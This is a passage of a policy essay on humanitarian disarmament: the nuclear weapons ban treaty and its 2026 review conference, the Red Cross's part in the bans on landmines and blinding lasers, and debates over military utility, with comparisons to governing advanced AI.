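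The Oslo conference of March 2013 drew 127 states, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty attended. Participants discussed what hospitals and relief agencies could do after a nuclear detonation, and the chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the survivors. IPPNW (2026) made the same case to the ban treaty's members, noting that the bomb destroyed 42 of Hiroshima's 45 hospitals. In February 2014, 146 states met in Nayarit, Mexico, where the chair argued that states had eliminated other kinds of weapons after outlawing them and called for negotiations on a binding treaty.

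The third conference, in Vienna in December 2014, drew 158 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom. At the end Austria pledged, in its own name, to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. The gap was that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but not nuclear ones. The International Court of Justice had advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Because Austria spoke only for itself, nobody could block the pledge, just as nobody could block Canada's invitation in 1996. Eventually 127 other governments endorsed what became known as the Humanitarian Pledge.

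The coalition then turned to the UN General Assembly. In August 2016 an Assembly working group, which the nuclear-armed states boycotted, recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. In the Assembly's disarmament committee that October, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Israel voted against a negotiating conference. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour, though it has never joined the treaty. The full Assembly approved the conference on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

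The talks had a mandate from the UN General Assembly, so they did not depend on any one government, and small states could send diplomats already posted to New York. Canada, Norway and Ireland had hosted talks for the earlier bans, but a single host would have been exposed to pressure from the nuclear powers and to changes in its own politics. Norway, for example, changed government seven months after hosting the Oslo conference, and in 2016 it voted against the negotiations.

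The Assembly also gave the treaty more authority, because a conference open to every UN member could more plausibly claim to speak for the world than a self-selected group of states could. This authority mattered more here than for landmines. A landmine ban does some good even if it has no influence on other states, because its members destroy their own mines. Most of the states that wanted a nuclear ban had already promised under the NPT never to get the weapons, so the new treaty would change little unless it influenced states that didn't join.

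The disadvantage was that opponents could join the talks without first accepting the goal, which the rules in Oslo and Dublin had required of voting states. They could have come in large numbers and tried to weaken the text, but nearly all of them stayed away. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired about four weeks of talks between March and July 2017. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

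### What members may not do, and how an owner could join

Few of the states that adopted the treaty could have built a nuclear weapon, so the bans on making and possessing them changed little for most. Other parts of Article 1, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), go further than the NPT. Members may not threaten to use nuclear weapons, and nuclear deterrence consists of that threat. They may not let another state station such weapons on their territory. They also may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids, which is a serious difficulty for any country that asks an ally to protect it with nuclear weapons. Some delegations also wanted the text to mention financing and the transit of weapons through a member's waters or airspace, but it does not.

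Article 4 describes how a nuclear-armed state could join the treaty. The state may disarm first and then have its disarmament verified, or join while still armed and disarm under a plan. A separate rule covers states that host another country's nuclear weapons.

| Position of the state | What it must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 but eliminated its programme before joining | Let an international authority verify that the programme is gone, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspection agreement in force within 18 months of joining |
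| Has nuclear weapons when it joins | Take them off operational status at once, submit a plan within 60 days, and destroy them under verification | Ten years, with extensions possible |
| Hosts another state's nuclear weapons when it joins | Have them removed | 90 days |

The treaty left the last two deadlines to its members, who set them at their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022. They put off choosing the international authority, reasoning that nothing required one yet and that the mechanism needed more technical work. If a nuclear-armed state joined before they chose one, the UN secretary-general would call a special meeting.

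Article 4 does not make one nuclear-armed state's disarmament depend on another's, so a state that joined alone would have to give up its weapons while its rivals kept theirs. Supporters can rightly reply that rivals are free to agree on reductions among themselves and then join together, and that Article 8 lets members add protocols on disarmament. But the hard bargaining would then take place in the kind of arms control talks that the ban was meant to bypass.

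Under Article 6, each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. The main responsibility for helping victims therefore falls on the members where they live, such as Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs. Article 7 requires other members to help if they are in a position to do so. It also makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting the countries it harmed, but no state that has used or tested them has joined the treaty.

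The drafters adapted this arrangement from the earlier humanitarian bans. Its practical defence is that survivors do not have to wait for Russia or the United States to accept blame. Article 6 also leaves intact any duties other states have under international law, but the treaty gives an affected country no new way to make a non-member pay.

### How stigma is supposed to reach the owners

At the 2022 meeting in Vienna, the members declared that they would carry out the treaty "with the aim of further stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons". They also hoped to build a peremptory norm, a rule of international law from which no state may exempt itself. Their action plan treats spreading the treaty's arguments as part of the work of expanding it, alongside collecting ratifications. The theory behind this has three premises:

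1. A widely supported ban makes nuclear weapons less legitimate, even for states that reject it.
2. As the weapons lose legitimacy, voters, allied governments and banks withdraw support that the owners rely on.
3. The loss of that support leads the owners to reduce their arsenals and eventually give them up.

The bans on biological and chemical weapons give only limited support to the idea that a treaty can make nuclear weapons illegitimate. Supporters of the nuclear ban cite them because states outlawed both kinds of weapon before destroying them all. But important owners had changed their minds before either ban existed. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention against them opened for signature, and both superpowers had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons before the chemical treaty was finished.

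Supporters of nuclear deterrence deny that the weapons are illegitimate. On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said they did not intend ever to join, and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. If deterrence does keep the peace, governments that joined the ban would be giving up something that protects their people.

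The treaty's members reply that deterrence can't be relied on to work forever. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the 2026 review conference, said that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons forever without ever using them "defies credibility", according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Even a small yearly risk adds up over time. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Much of the harm would also fall on countries that had no say. IPPNW warned that a war fought with a fraction of today's weapons could leave more than 95% of people in Finland without adequate nutrition within two years, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

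Neither argument refutes the other. A defender of deterrence can accept the arithmetic and still think that a world without nuclear weapons would have more large conventional wars, some of which might restart a nuclear arms race. The two sides disagree about which risk is greater, and there is too little history to measure either one well.

Other critics say that the ban damages the legitimacy of the NPT, which the five main nuclear powers have joined. One complaint is that the TPNW does not require the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than the basic agreement. The NPT doesn't require it either, and the TPNW forbids members to drop any inspection commitments they had when it took effect. Another complaint is that Article 18 places the ban above the NPT, because it protects members' duties under earlier treaties only "where those obligations are consistent with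 the Treaty". Supporters answer that the NPT obliges nobody to have nuclear weapons, so a state can obey both. In Vienna, TPNW members called the NPT the cornerstone of the disarmament regime.

The NPT is in trouble. Its review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed to agree on an outcome. The TPNW may have added to the ill feeling, but it cannot explain all three failures. The first came before the TPNW existed, and Russia caused the second by rejecting language about a nuclear plant it had occupied in Ukraine. In 2026 the fourth revised draft still mentioned the TPNW, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, although negotiators had by then removed several stronger passages on disarmament.

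The 2026 conference was also discouraging for supporters of the ban. The news agency IPS noted that governments there repeatedly praised the NPT but seldom acknowledged the TPNW. The nuclear powers meet the ban's supporters at this conference, but they showed no sign there that the ban is changing what they consider legitimate.

If nuclear weapons lose legitimacy, voters, allies and banks might put pressure on the states that have them. Allies look the most promising of the three because they have something definite to withdraw. Several European members of NATO host American nuclear bombs, and any that joined the ban would have to have them removed within 90 days. Banks can refuse to finance the companies that build the weapons. Some nuclear powers have evidently taken the possibility of such pressure seriously, since the Vienna declaration deplores their efforts to discourage other states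 from joining.

So far no state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons has joined. In these countries, fear has recently outweighed the stigma against nuclear weapons. Germany and Norway observed the members' first two meetings but stayed away from the third, in 2025, when fear of Russia had made them value NATO's nuclear protection more. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, declined even to observe the 2026 conference. Akira Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese campaigner with ICAN, describes in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* a debate in Japan over relaxing its rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country. He connects the debate to a new American nuclear cruise missile that might be deployed in East Asia.

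Campaigners can lobby parliaments and shame companies in London or Paris, but they can do very little of this in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. Critics conclude that a successful campaign would disarm the democracies and leave nuclear weapons with governments that tolerate no campaigns. This objection is stronger against the nuclear ban than against the landmine ban, because a country can replace its mines with other weapons but would have no equivalent substitute for nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival.

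Supporters reply that closed governments also care about their standing abroad, particularly in the developing countries that make up most of the treaty's membership. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, explicit or implicit. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The ban's supporters see this as a sign that their language is spreading. They may be right, but China and India had their own reasons to want Russia restrained in Ukraine, and the statement committed no country to disarm.

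Even sympathetic observers doubt that the pressure is sufficient. The Arms Control Association, an American NGO, told the 2026 conference in *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) that the treaty has reinforced norms against nuclear threats, use and testing but "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". The association pointed to threats to resume testing, soaring spending and the end of the last limits on the largest arsenals, all within five years.

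It recommended that members use their own meetings with Washington, Moscow and Beijing to press for a freeze on the size of nuclear forces, a successor to New START and continued restraint on testing. These demands rely more on ordinary diplomacy than on stigma, and a nuclear-armed state could meet them without accepting that its weapons are illegitimate. Defenders of the original theory can answer that norms take decades to work, and five years is too short a time to prove them wrong. But a theory that predicts results only after several decades offers little help to anyone who needs them sooner, as many advocates of limits on frontier AI believe they do.

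### The first review conference, 2026

The treaty requires a review after five years, and its members held the first in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. South Africa, which presided, is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Consensus is much easier to reach here than in the CCW because the governments most likely to object have not joined the treaty.

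*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* quotes the members' declaration as rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". They had used similar words in 2022. According to Kawasaki, they also expressed alarm at talk that makes the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal, heavier reliance on them in military policy, the improvement and expansion of arsenals, and moves to deploy new types.

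The members also warned that building AI into nuclear command, control and early-warning systems would increase the danger. They called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure adequate and effective human control, so that AI never makes the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) led with this appeal. The Arms Control Association asked more specifically for technical talks among the five NPT nuclear powers on the risks of AI in their nuclear systems, with regular public reports. Both are requests, because the treaty gives its members no power over the states that would have to comply.

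The members made more practical progress on helping victims, which they can do without the nuclear powers. On 2 December the conference heard from people harmed by nuclear weapons and from groups that work with them. *声を上げる世界の核被害者* (Kawasaki, 2026) lists Aboriginal Australians and French Polynesians affected by tests, Korean survivors of the 1945 bombings, a youth group from Kazakhstan, and supporters of Japanese fishermen exposed to fallout from the American test at Bikini.

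The conference agreed to create a mechanism that connects affected countries and communities with those offering help. It also set up a special committee to work out how the international trust fund that members had been discussing would be organised, run and financed, but did not create the fund, according to *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (2026), a report in Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Financing is the hardest part, because the states that caused most of the damage are outside the treaty and many of its members are poor. Forty-six states attended as observers. The members will next meet in New York from 27 November to 1 December 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

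## The Red Cross and the authority to call a weapon unacceptable

The campaigns for all three bans depended on the judgement that each weapon does more harm than war can justify. Governments and armies often discount this judgement when it comes from campaigners, but find it harder to dismiss when it comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC is a private Swiss association, founded in 1863, that helps victims of war on all sides and is the guardian of the laws of war. Its authority comes from its legal mandate, medical evidence from its own hospitals, and its neutrality between enemies.

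### A mandate from states and access to both sides

Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. The conventions let the ICRC visit prisoners of war and interned civilians. They also give it what the ICRC calls a broad right of initiative, so it may offer its services to warring parties without being asked. The ICRC is an ordinary association under Swiss law, but according to its *Our mandate and mission*, it has a status equivalent to that of an international organisation.

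The statutes of the Red Cross movement also charge the ICRC with preparing new humanitarian law, as Maresca and Maslen point out in *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines*. The ICRC drafted the texts from which governments negotiated the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols. Unlike an NGO lobbying for a weapons ban, the ICRC is doing a job that governments gave it when it proposes one.

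The ICRC's neutrality has practical origins. The ICRC recounts that it did not at first plan to work on battlefields, but national Red Cross societies, which seemed too close to their own governments, asked it to send relief workers. No government appoints its members, who are all Swiss and choose their own successors. A country at war has good reason to cooperate with the ICRC, which may be able to reach that country's soldiers held by the other side. The ICRC also accepts that soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so an officer cannot easily dismiss it as opposed to all weapons. Neutrality does not make it popular, though. Alternatives Humanitaires, a journal on humanitarian work, describes frequent criticism by Ukrainians and others of the ICRC's work in the war in Ukraine.

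The ICRC may also influence which weapons attract a campaign. Carpenter (2011), in *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, compared landmines and blinding lasers, which states had restricted, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners were then largely ignoring. She argued that much depends on whether the best-connected organisations take up an issue. The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons later that year, according to its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), and NGOs launched a campaign against them in 2013. That sequence fits her argument, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that such organisations often have less control over the agenda than earlier research suggested, because many other groups and professionals compete to lead on an issue.

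### What the surgeons counted

The ICRC's case against mines began with the injuries treated in its hospitals. In 1991 two of its surgeons, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, described 754 mine casualties and sorted them by pattern of injury. Some had stepped on a buried mine and taken the full force of the blast, some had been farther away and had fragment wounds, and some had been handling the mine when it exploded. A later medical study, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, calls this work an important basis of the campaign for a ban.

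*Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* (Coupland and Russbach, 1994) gives larger numbers from the wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan. Of 3,264 patients with mine injuries, 1,284 (39%) needed one leg amputated and another 110 (3%) needed both. About a third were women, girls, boys under 16 or men over 50. The surgeons used that group to estimate the share of non-combatants. Their estimate is probably too low because it treats every man between 16 and 50 as a fighter.

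The data had a large gap because probably fewer than one in ten Afghan mine victims reached an ICRC hospital, but little better information existed. Military doctors, if they wrote about mine injuries at all, discussed them as combat casualties.

The surgeons' reports led the ICRC's medical division to hold a symposium in Montreux in April 1993, according to the ICRC's *Mines*. It brought together 60 officers, diplomats, doctors, lawyers, weapons specialists and mine clearers, who concluded that removing a mine cost about 100 times as much as buying and laying it. According to ICRC (1994), participants generally thought a total ban was the best solution, but a number called it unrealistic. The military experts found it hard to imagine operations without antipersonnel mines. A ban on mines without self-destruct mechanisms seemed more achievable, although about one in ten of these mechanisms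 failed.

In January 1994 the ICRC consulted another group of military experts, who generally agreed that the mines were necessary. The ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, still called for a total ban that year. The ICRC later answered the experts with a study by a retired Canadian brigadier, who found that the mines had limited military value.

Medical evidence alone did not persuade enough governments. After the CCW review conference stalled in Vienna, the ICRC launched an international media campaign on 22 November 1995. Maresca and Maslen describe it as the organisation's largest to date, with donated advertising space worth more than $3 million and a potential audience of over 700 million people. Sommaruga said that, with most military powers still resisting a ban, the solution "will have to rely on the dictates of the public conscience" (ICRC, 1995). The phrase comes from an 1899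 clause in the laws of war, under which humanity and public conscience still protect people where no treaty applies. The ICRC could therefore present the campaign as part of its legal work.

In *International Conference for the Total Prohibition of Anti-personnel Mines*, Sommaruga (1997) told the Brussels conference that consensus talks often end at the lowest common denominator. He argued that clear bans spread more easily over time, even if some states stay out at first. He also presented new evidence, a register of landmine incidents that had killed or injured some 7,404 people in 41 countries and territories in 1996.

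That April the ICRC had hosted a seminar in Harare for twelve southern African states. African governments later defeated the American amendments in Oslo. They had strong reasons of their own, but the ICRC was well placed to encourage them because it was neutral and already treated mine victims.

The ICRC has been less able to keep governments in the treaty. In June 2025 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that civilians would suffer if the consensus against mines fractured (ICRC, 2025), but five European states still left the treaty.

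### An attempt to measure unacceptable harm

The laws of war forbid weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", but they do not specify how much suffering is unnecessary. In the late 1990s Coupland and other experts tried to answer this with data. Their project, called SIrUS after the first letters of the rule's key words, drew on ICRC records of more than 26,000 weapon injuries and on military medical studies. They worked out what bullets, bombs and shells normally do to people, then proposed that a weapon breaks the rule if its design leads to any of these effects:

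- a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- death for more than 25% of casualties in the field, or more than 5% of those who reach hospital;
- wounds of grade 3, the most severe on the Red Cross scale;
- effects for which no well-recognised and proven treatment exists.

Chemical weapons, exploding bullets, blinding lasers and buried antipersonnel mines all met at least one criterion, while ordinary rifles and artillery did not. The criteria would probably have missed cluster munitions, however, because their fragments cause familiar wounds and the objection to them is that they hit civilians.

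In January 2001 the ICRC discussed the project with government experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China (Daoust, 2001, *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project*). Some experts criticised the wound scale, but the legal objection was more serious. McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed new weapons, explains in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003) that the criteria "provided only half the equation" because they measured suffering but not whether an army needed the weapon. The International Court of Justice defines unnecessary suffering as harm beyond what is unavoidable in reaching a legitimate military aim. By that definition, a weapon that killed 30% of casualties could be lawful if no less harmful weapon could achieve the same aim.

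This objection is sound against the original criteria but less fair to the version governments were considering in 2001. By 1999 the ICRC was asking states only to check whether a weapon had such effects and, if so, to weigh them against its military usefulness and the alternatives. Even so, the proposals were not widely accepted, according to *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002). One likely reason is that a numerical threshold would have obliged governments to justify any weapon that crossed it.

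The experts did agree that states should take legal reviews of their own new weapons seriously, as Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Governments were willing to use the ICRC's medical evidence but wanted to make the final judgement themselves.

### Warnings before the harm

The ICRC has sometimes acted before there were many victims. In 1990 it learned that lasers designed to blind soldiers were under development. Eye specialists advised that there was no effective treatment for the retinal bleeding these lasers cause, and governments banned the weapons in 1995, before their use had spread.

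The ICRC could speak about nuclear weapons from experience, having supported the Japanese Red Cross in helping survivors at Hiroshima. It called on states to prohibit the weapons as early as September 1945, according to its *2015 Review Conference of the Parties* (2015). Its president, Kellenberger, renewed the call in *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end* (2010), addressing diplomats in Geneva two weeks before that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He said the debate should not rest on military doctrine and power politics alone. He found it difficult to see how any use of nuclear weapons could comply with the laws of war, and he warned that the world had no adequate means of helping the survivors.

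Kellenberger's argument about relief avoided the dispute over deterrence, because the ICRC only had to report what it and other agencies could do after a nuclear war, not predict whether one would happen. The review conference expressed similar concern about the humanitarian consequences, and the 2013 Oslo conference took up the question of relief. His appeal helped give a humanitarian case to the governments that later wrote the ban, but it did not persuade the nuclear-armed states to disarm.

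The ICRC has relied mostly on law, ethics and analogy in objecting to autonomous weapons. ICRC (2021) objects that these weapons strike when their sensors match something to a general target profile, so the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". The ICRC compares this with landmines, which also strike without anyone choosing the victim. The comparison is fair on that point, but an autonomous weapon with good sensors might be able to distinguish a soldier from a child, which a mine cannot do.

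In 2021, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and asked governments to restrict all others. The restrictions would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies use the weapons. They would also require human supervisors who can switch the weapons off. Frank Sauer, a German security researcher, called the announcement "potentially game-changing" and said the ICRC's positions had greatly influenced the bans on mines and blinding lasers, according to Defense One (2021). Another expert expected governments to start arguing over what counts as unpredictable.

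In October 2023 Spoljaric and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly urged world leaders to negotiate a treaty on these weapons by 2026. The *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the President of the ICRC* presented the new rules as preventive. The appeal combined the legal standing of the ICRC and the UN, but neither could override the consensus rule in the Geneva talks.

### Who could fill this role for advanced AI

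The ICRC is unlikely to take on advanced AI in general, since its main statements on AI in 2025 and 2026 concern war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) called binding rules on autonomous weapons urgent, according to Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker writing on the ICRC's blog. In March 2026, the ICRC defended acting early by citing the ban on blinding lasers and an 1868 ban on exploding bullets. It also renewed its call to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain (ICRC, 2026).

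The same worry applies to the largest AI models, whose workings their developers cannot fully explain, but the ICRC uses this test only for weapons. Its mandate covers armed conflict and other large-scale violence. It could also lose the trust it needs to work on both sides of a war if it joined a dispute over whether companies may build superintelligence.

Several other bodies have part of what gives the ICRC its authority:

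| Body | Mandate | Evidence | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Geneva Conventions, for war and other violence | Its own hospitals and field staff | Works on both sides of wars |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution of 2025, for non-military AI | Reviews of existing research | 40 experts from all regions, serving in a personal capacity |
| International AI Safety Report | A request from governments at a 2023 summit | Reviews of existing research | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries |
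| National AI security institutes | Their own governments | Direct tests of AI models | Belong to states that compete over AI |
| UN secretary-general | UN Charter | Depends on others | Serves all members, but the United States and China can each veto an appointment |

The national AI institutes have the most direct evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests how well leading models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the institutes depend largely on companies for early access to models, whereas the ICRC's surgeons collected data in their own hospitals. The institutes' tests also measure what a model can do rather than how many people it has hurt.

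The institutes' main weakness is their lack of neutrality. In 2025 the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the US commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. China would have little reason to trust that institute's judgment about which systems are too dangerous to build.

The UN panel has a better claim to speak for the world, although the United States opposed its appointment. But the General Assembly asked it for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can describe how likely or severe a harm is, but it has no mandate to call a technology unacceptable. The ICRC did both, as its surgeons counted the amputations and its president demanded a ban. For AI, a scientific panel might supply the findings and the secretary-general might make the appeal.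 Religious leaders can also make moral appeals, as Pope Leo XIV did in May 2026 when he called for "disarming" AI, but they would need technical evidence from others.

Any such body would have to make its case largely without victims of the harms people fear most. Blinding lasers show that this is possible, but doctors already understood the injury and agreed that they could not treat it. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI would escape human control. Kellenberger's argument about relief may therefore be the more useful precedent. An AI body could examine whether governments and companies could contain a system that had escaped control, and report its findings without settling how likely an escape is.

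The SIrUS project shows the risk of relying on numbers alone. A proposal to prohibit any model that scores above a certain level on tests of dangerous abilities would invite the objection governments raised in 2001, that such a standard measures danger without considering the benefits. Supporters would need to show that safer systems could provide most of the same benefits.

A new organisation could start work without a treaty. The ICRC began as a private committee and was already working on both sides of battlefields when states formally recognised its role. An AI equivalent could start by investigating serious incidents for companies and governments in both the United States and China, on terms that each side trusted. To get that access, it would probably have to keep some findings confidential, which would make it harder to warn the public.

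## Whether a ban needs a weapon that armies can do without

Sceptics argue that humanitarian disarmament succeeded because governments gave up landmines and cluster munitions when their armies no longer needed them. If they are right, even better campaigning will not make the same method work for AI, which armies want more each year.

The claim turns on military utility, which means how much a weapon helps an army reach its aims, compared with the substitutes it has. A ban succeeds, on this view, only when utility is low, either because the weapon achieves little or because something else does the same job. People hold the claim in three versions:

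- The strong version makes low utility a necessary condition. One useful weapon that its owners gave up would refute it.
- The weak version says that low utility raises the odds of a ban, alongside other influences.
- The constructed version says that utility is partly a matter of opinion, which campaigns can change.

In *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, Petrova (2018) rejects the strong version of this claim, which she attributes to realists, who explain world politics by power and interest. She argues that NGOs moved decisions about weapons out of closed military circles and used the laws of war that armies already accepted to test officers' arguments.

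Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, defend something close to the weak version in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argue that states weigh a weapon's perceived military value against its perceived horribleness, and that an agreement also needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, a way to check compliance, and a manageable number of states whose consent matters. The legal scholar Sean Watts, in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), likewise treats effectiveness as one of several traits, along with a weapon's novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat its wounds, how disruptive it is, and its notoriety.

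*Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), political scientist Richard Price's study of the landmine campaign, argues that campaigners can change whether a weapon is seen as necessary. Armies had long taken the usefulness of mines for granted. By Price's account, campaigners changed that assumption by shifting the burden of proof and by linking mines to weapons that already carried a stigma, such as poison gas.

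### Twenty-six conflicts and two unanimous panels

Landmines offer the best evidence because military officers argued in public about how useful they were. In January 1994 the ICRC consulted government experts, who all agreed that mines were irreplaceable. But the ICRC could find no published research on whether this was true, so it commissioned some.

Patrick Blagden, a former British Army brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, wrote most of the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996). He surveyed 26 conflicts since 1940, from the desert campaigns of the Second World War to the month-long Ecuador-Peru war of 1995. He relied on published histories, officers' written submissions and his own visits to mined countries, and had no access to classified records. Officers from eight countries met in Geneva in February 1996 and agreed on the study's conclusions. By August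 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed them.

Blagden found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines of all kinds to hold Kuwait, and American planners expected one division to need 18 hours to break through, but it took two hours. In Rhodesia, guerrillas with shovels dug through a 359-kilometre minefield that the army had stopped watching. Chinese infantry in Korea walked across the UN forces' minefields, accepted the losses, and took mines from the fields for their own use.

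The study also described substitutes for mines. South African forces had guarded a border with sensors that alerted a soldier in an armoured post, who then decided whether to fire explosive charges mounted on poles. One South African specialist estimated that an intruder has perhaps a 10% chance of stepping on a mine in an ordinary minefield, but is almost certain to trip a continuous line of sensors.

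The study's independence is open to question. The ICRC had called for a ban two years earlier, and it chose the officers, who attended in a personal capacity. Within 25 months it had convened two panels on the same weapon, and each unanimously gave an answer that pointed in the opposite direction from the other's. The weapon had barely changed in that time, so the difference probably owes more to who sat on each panel.

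Blagden had written that none of the armies in Vietnam kept full records of their minefields. Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, replied that Australian engineers had recorded, fenced and later cleared theirs, and the ICRC printed his reply. But even a well-recorded minefield can harm the army that laid it. Tollefsen and Evans (2025) report in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that mines from one 11-kilometre Australian barrier in Vietnam killed 55 Australian soldiers and injured some 250, about a tenth of the country's casualties in the war.

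A more serious problem is that Blagden's test is very demanding. Few weapons decide a war by themselves, but a weapon that doesn't may still save the lives of the soldiers who use it. *Tactical Impact of Removing Antipersonnel Landmines* (Roy 2000), a paper for Canada's defence department, collects evidence of these smaller effects. In one American computer model, a defending US battalion suffered about 10% more casualties without antipersonnel mines, and 70% more without either antipersonnel or anti-tank mines. The Pentagon told Congress in 1997 that doing without antipersonnel mines would raise US casualties by 35% in a European war and by 15% in Southwest Asia.

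These numbers depend heavily on the scenario. The 10% figure assumes an enemy who attacks on foot, over ground that suits mines. Still, Roy and Friesen reached a similar middle position from historical evidence in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines* (1999). They concluded that mines slowed movement and spread fear but did not win wars, and that mines and booby traps caused up to 11% of American deaths in action in Vietnam.

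Roy then used war games to see what could replace the mines. The best mix against a mass infantry assault combined barbed wire, automatic grenade launchers and Claymores, which are directional charges that a soldier sets off by remote control and that the treaty allows. Together they made up for the missing mines, so most armies did have a substitute, though it might require more ammunition, manpower and transport.

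### Generals on both sides

In April 1996, fifteen retired US commanders (fourteen generals and an admiral, by The Independent's count) asked President Clinton to seek a total ban on antipersonnel mines. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, and James Hollingsworth, a former commander of US troops in Korea, where the Pentagon most wanted to keep its mines. According to Human Rights Watch, they wrote that the mines were "not essential" given the other weapons available.

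Fifteen months later, 24 retired four-star generals urged Clinton to resist any moratorium on self-destructing mines, according to Kozaryn's *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (1997). Their request covered only that type of mine, but it still contradicted the 1996 letter, which had asked for a ban on every type. Campaigners answered with a report, announced in Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997), that was based on fifteen volumes of unpublished US Army documents about the damage American mines had done in Korea and Vietnam.

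Clinton sided with his serving commanders. The supportive letter helped make a ban respectable, but such letters are poor predictors of what governments will do. In December 1996, 61 retired officers from 17 countries called for the elimination of nuclear weapons, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Over 60 retired military leaders call for nuclear weapons abolition* (1996). In a statement reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, two American generals, one of whom had commanded the country's strategic nuclear forces, said these weapons were "of sharply reduced utility". A treaty banning nuclear weapons followed, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

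Officers do not oppose all bans, either. General Gordon Sullivan, as chief of staff of the US Army, fought a proposed moratorium on mines in 1994, warning that giving up one useful weapon for humanitarian reasons would endanger many other weapons. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC support continues to grow* lists him, along with Schwarzkopf, among the backers of the chemical weapons treaty. The treaty also bound America's rivals, whereas the moratorium would have applied only to the United States.

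### A ban on blinding that kept the laser

The CCW protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, is the clearest case of a weapon being banned before it was used in battle. Several armies had been interested in such lasers. A Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted one to defeat enemy optics. The Pentagon at first resisted a ban, but a few weeks before the protocol was adopted, it renounced lasers designed to blind.

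The protocol is narrow. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently as one of their combat functions. It does not cover blindness that results incidentally from the lawful use of other lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment. Armies therefore kept the rangefinders and target designators they valued most, and already had bullets and shells to stop enemy soldiers.

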